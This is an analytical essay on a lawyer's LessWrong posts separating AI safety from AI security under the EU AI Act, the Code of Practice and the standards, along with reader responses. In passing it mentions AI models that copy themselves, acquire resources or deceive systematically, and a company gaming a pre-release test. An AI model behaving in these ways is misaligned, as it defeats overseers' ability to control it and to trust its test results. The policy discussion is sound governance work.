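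The documentation passage is even more useful to her than the recital because it is in a binding annex. *Annex XI* requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe in detail, where applicable, how they carried out adversarial testing and how they adapted the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model after its main training.) The annex sets no standard for the quality of that alignment work. An official who reads the documentation could notice that a company has tested only for attacks, but outside researchers can't see it because it is confidential.

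### The Code of Practice and the standards

The Code of Practice, which appeared after Hernandez's post, makes the clear distinction she wanted between safety and security. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which must keep the systemic risks from a model acceptable throughout its life. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model. Commitment 6 exempts some less capable models, but they must still meet Commitment 5. A company that signs the Code can't use good protection against theft as a substitute for safety mitigations.

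The Code also helps address misuse, which fitted neither of Hernandez's definitions well. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it.

But these commitments apply to few models. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page, the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. That threshold is under review. A firm that sells a CV-screening tool has to look to the standards for high-risk systems instead.

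These standards also seem likely to keep the subjects separate. Nolte and colleagues note that the Commission's request to the standards bodies lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate topics. Cybersecurity also has its own draft standard, prEN 18282.

There was less guidance on robustness when Tamponi and colleagues reviewed the field in November 2025. The EU standards bodies had adopted only one international document on the subject, a technical report on neural networks. It gives an overview of test methods and describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. Further standards were in development, but it was uncertain how specific they would be.

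A definition that broad leaves the provider to choose the circumstances, so the substitution Hernandez described could happen here. A company could test its chatbot against attackers, find that it performs well and call it robust. Tamponi and colleagues propose that every assessment state which aspect of performance must remain stable and which disturbances it must withstand. For instance, protection against attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus. If a standard required both statements, the company with the medicines chatbot would have to write down that it had measured only resistance to trick questions. This would expose the gap even if the standard never used the words "safety" and "security".

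It would not settle how good the results have to be. Article 15 gives no figure for an "appropriate" level of robustness or cybersecurity. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets out questions for checking whether AI recruitment tools comply with the Act. These include separate questions about which thresholds count as "appropriate" for robustness and for cybersecurity, and a question about whether the cybersecurity measures affect the other requirements.

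Since the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, no company has yet had to defend such a figure under them. Even with clear terms, the company in the example could run both kinds of test, tick both boxes on the Fraunhofer checklist and still argue that 3,000 harmful answers in 100,000 sessions is an appropriate level.

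## How did readers respond, and where did she take the argument next?

Hardly anyone responded at first. By June 2026, *For Policy’s Sake* had 6 points, which LessWrong readers award by voting, and 11 comments. Roughly half of the comments were by Hernandez herself, and the rest seem to come from two readers. Her later posts did much better, as the profile page of Hernandez shows:

| Published | Subject of the post | Points | Comments |
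|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2025 | What regulation can and can't cover | 3 | 1 |
| 4 April 2025 | AI safety and AI security | 6 | 11 |
| 22 April 2025 | EU rules for general-purpose models | 62 | 13 |
| 20 September 2025 | A ban on artificial general intelligence | 253 | 63 |

The lack of response to the 4 April post mattered because the post was a request for help. LessWrong points show what readers like, but they are weak evidence of whether an argument is right.

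### The comments

In the thread, Hernandez complained that this was "the second time now" and asked what she was doing wrong. Both readers mostly answered that question. One advised her to split the framework into short questions and put the background in collapsible sections, saying that people come to LessWrong more for amusement than for useful work. This reader also pointed out that she had mistakenly listed human well-being among the things AI safety "seeks to prevent".

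The other reader welcomed her attempt to precisely define words that people use carelessly, but found the post so wordy that it took a long time to see what she wanted. This reader also doubted that better definitions would reduce "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Hernandez replied that regulators often put safety and security in one "conceptual bucket", and gave her example of adversarial testing.

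Her reply explains why a compliance lawyer might care, but it doesn't address catastrophe. To do that, she would have needed an example of a developer running the wrong kind of test and a very dangerous model reaching the public as a result. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable models to use adversarial testing against systemic risks, so clearer vocabulary might change less for those models than for ordinary products.

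She seems to have taken some of the advice. The slip about well-being is gone, and her "main ask", which the second reader had found only at the very end, is now near the top.

Nobody in the thread told her how they would use the two terms or raised a hard case, such as the model that copies itself. It is therefore unclear from the thread whether engineers would accept her definitions.

The first reader came closest to commenting on substance, warning that organisations had "heavily abused" the words "AI safety" and "AI alignment" through safetywashing, which means presenting work as safety work to look responsible. Some LessWrong users therefore say "AI notkilleveryoneism", though the reader admitted that policymakers might laugh at it. Safetywashing is a bigger problem for Hernandez than the reader suggested. She wanted to stop companies from passing off security measures as safety, but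 a company can also run a weak safety test and correctly label it as safety.

Hernandez answered with her remark about policymakers who thought alignment was a security ideal. The reader urged her to say from the start that she talks to policymakers, since many people on LessWrong would like to reach them and can't. When asked who these policymakers were, she mentioned influential think tanks and members of a European Commission "expert panel" that she had recently joined. So at least some of the confusion she reported was among people who advise on rules, and may not extend to the officials who write them. She didn't identify the panel, but it can't have been the Commission's Scientific Panel of independent experts on general-purpose AI, which was still taking applications months later.

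### A call for comments on EU rules

Less than three weeks later, Hernandez published *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*. It was longer than the post that readers had called wordy, but it opened by asking alignment and interpretability researchers to respond to the Commission's consultation on guidelines for general-purpose models. The consultation was open to anyone in the world until 22 May 2025.

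Much of the post explains how the Commission proposed to decide which models count as general-purpose. It would presume that a model is general-purpose if it can generate text or images and its training took more than 10^22 floating-point operations. A developer could estimate the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values the model learns) and the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with one billion parameters and two trillion training tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^22, just over the threshold. A company that modified someone else's model could also become a provider if the modification used more than a third of the threshold number of operations and materially changed how the model behaves.

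Hernandez called this standard "crude but actionable". She wanted researchers to say whether computation is a good enough proxy for risk, and which interpretability audits should count as reducing systemic risk. She now hardly mentioned security as a competitor to alignment, and instead feared that the rules would concentrate on copyright and "vague definitions of bias" and neglect alignment.

A commenter whose organisation had supported work on the Code of Practice rejected Hernandez's original claim that AI safety was under-represented. The commenter wrote that many safety organisations had contributed and that respected governance researchers held almost all the chair and vice-chair positions. Hernandez conceded that she had let her personal opinion "shine through" and changed the text to say that more feedback from alignment and interpretability researchers was needed.

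She held to a narrower point, that the third draft of the Code was vague about how to document misalignment risks and didn't mention interpretability. The commenter replied that the Code was meant to set outcomes, and that interpretability techniques weren't yet good enough to be mandatory. Hernandez agreed that making companies disclose which of these techniques they had used would not yet be very useful.

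This was a better technical answer than any she got under the earlier post, and it weakens her case for writing interpretability research into the standards for Article 13. If the methods are immature, requiring them could produce paperwork as shallow as the explanations she wanted to replace.

Another commenter doubted that EU rules matter, since the leading AI companies are based elsewhere and could leave the EU market. Hernandez answered that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were "the main signatories already". When someone asked for evidence, she said the companies had expressed willingness to sign and were still lobbying.

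### The AGI ban and her own definition of safety

Hernandez returned to definitions in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, her most popular post. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people. Some campaigners who want to ban AGI define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez argued that a ban on an outcome can't take effect until the outcome has happened, and after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it.

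This overstates the problem a little. "Could lead to" describes a risk, and a regulator can act on a risk before anything happens. But someone would have to prove the risk, and her experience of companies carries more weight on that point. She compared the likely result with multinationals that stay within tax law and still get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. She thought an AGI ban would probably fall under product-safety law, where companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business.

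She preferred the approach of nuclear treaties, which in her account set measurable limits such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. For AI, she suggested looking at capabilities like autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception, though only as illustrations. She also wanted strict liability, so that a company would be liable for exceeding the limits regardless of intent. If safety researchers didn't supply such definitions, she expected policymakers to fall back on limits on computation.

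One commenter pointed out that many proposals already use limits of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, want to ban ownership of more than eight top-end AI chips. Hernandez admitted that her claim had been "probably too broad".

Others questioned whether precision helps. One commenter said the US ban on assault weapons regulated many features that had little to do with how dangerous a gun is. Another, who works in Tokyo, said Japan's tax authority keeps the limits of what is allowed ambiguous and is readier than Western authorities to penalise companies for approaching those limits. Hernandez didn't think this would work in Europe without strict liability, and worried that companies would move their riskiest projects abroad.

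The Japanese example is a problem for her whole approach. She assumes that clear terms make a law harder to evade, but a company can also use them to work out exactly how far it can legally go.

Hernandez never applied her September standard to her own definitions, and her April definition of "AI safety" would not meet it. Behaving "in ways that avoid causing harm" is an outcome, and nobody could tell from that phrase whether the hypothetical medicines chatbot is safe enough to sell. A rule that met her standard would have to specify a set of ordinary questions, a maximum rate of harmful answers and a test before release. The company might then train the chatbot on questions very like those in the test, which is the sort of gaming she warned about.

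In her defence, Hernandez wrote the April definitions to sort research and allocate responsibility, and definitions for that purpose can be vaguer than a prohibition. But she also wanted regulation to reward safety research, and officials can't do that without deciding which research qualifies.

Her illustrative list from September also combines two categories she had separated in April, when she put self-replicating agents under security and deceptive ones under safety. She now treated both as dangerous capabilities that a ban might target, without needing to sort them into safety and security.

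A moderator found it ironic that a post about precise definitions contained so much phrasing that seemed to come from a language model. Hernandez said the ideas were hers, and that she had used a model to shorten the text because a reader of an earlier post had told her to be less verbose.

### From drafting the law to applying it

In 2026, Hernandez turned to the people who apply the law inside companies, often privacy officers, compliance staff and in-house lawyers who have had little contact with AI safety research. She wrote that many of them may think "AI safety" means a penetration test on ChatGPT before the company starts using it. A penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weak points, is a security measure, so these staff would be confusing safety with security, as she had described in 2025.

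Hernandez had described another confusion in an earlier note, about compliance lawyers who think AI safety means "don't be racist". A sharper line between safety and security would help people who think AI safety means penetration tests, but not these lawyers.

To show that privacy staff largely handle AI risk, she cited figures from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The figures are real, but some are older than her account suggests. She wrote that more than 50% of respondents designing AI governance were building it on privacy programmes, and that more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. The IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* contains almost the same sentence and credits an earlier IAPP study, the *Privacy and AI Governance Report* (2023). That study drew on interviews in six industries and on sessions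 with 120 privacy leaders in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Privacy leaders may also be more likely than others to work in companies that build AI governance on privacy.

Her other figures come from the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025), which uses a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. Hernandez presented the numbers as coming from firms such as Mastercard and IBM, but those firms only provided separate case studies. In the survey, privacy teams had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of cases, legal and compliance teams in another 22%, IT in 17% and security in 5%.

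The last number is relevant to her 2025 example, in which a company wrongly leaves adversarial testing to its security team. Security teams seldom lead AI governance, so the mistake would more often start with a lawyer or privacy officer who asks for the wrong test, though a privacy officer could still delegate the test to the security team.

Hernandez considered it crucial that 67% of respondents were confident about complying with the AI Act where privacy teams were in charge, compared with 36% where IT was. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* puts the overall figure at 52%. But respondents rated their own confidence, a few months before the Act entered into force. If some of them think AI safety means penetration testing, their confidence is weak evidence that they can comply.

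A better figure for her purpose is the 49% who named a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies as an obstacle. The same share named a lack of understanding of their compliance obligations, so legal training seems necessary too.

Hernandez used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as a cautionary example. The law created the role of data protection officer and requires these officers to be independent and report to top management. She cited a 2023 review by 25 supervisory authorities, which drew more than 17,000 responses and found officers who lacked sufficient resources, expertise or independence. She concluded that even a law that had "mandated the existence of the gatekeeper" could fail in practice.

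A commenter who had met Meta's data protection team objected to the word "gatekeeper" because a gatekeeper can block a decision, while data protection officers can only advise, and businesses frequently ignore them. Hernandez agreed that this happens in practice, but thought legislators had meant the officer to make sure companies followed the law. Instead, companies ignore the officer's advice and later ask the same person to "make this compliant".

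The commenter has the better reading of the law, and the objection also applies to her proposal to train these people in AI safety. A privacy officer who understands alignment can give better advice, but the company can still ignore it.

Another commenter argued that if very powerful AI arrives soon, governance will matter at only a few companies. Hernandez replied that lawyers who advise large customers can steer money towards safer AI. She developed this idea after a five-day seminar in September 2026, which the training organisation ML4Good ran with her employer EquiStamp for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals. It covered how developers train and evaluate AI models, and where vendors' safety claims fail. In *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp*, Hernandez (2026) argues that people inside companies can change practice through tighter contracts and closer scrutiny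 of suppliers. For instance, a hospital's lawyer could refuse to approve the medicines chatbot until the vendor supplies the chatbot's error rate in ordinary sessions as well as its results against attackers.
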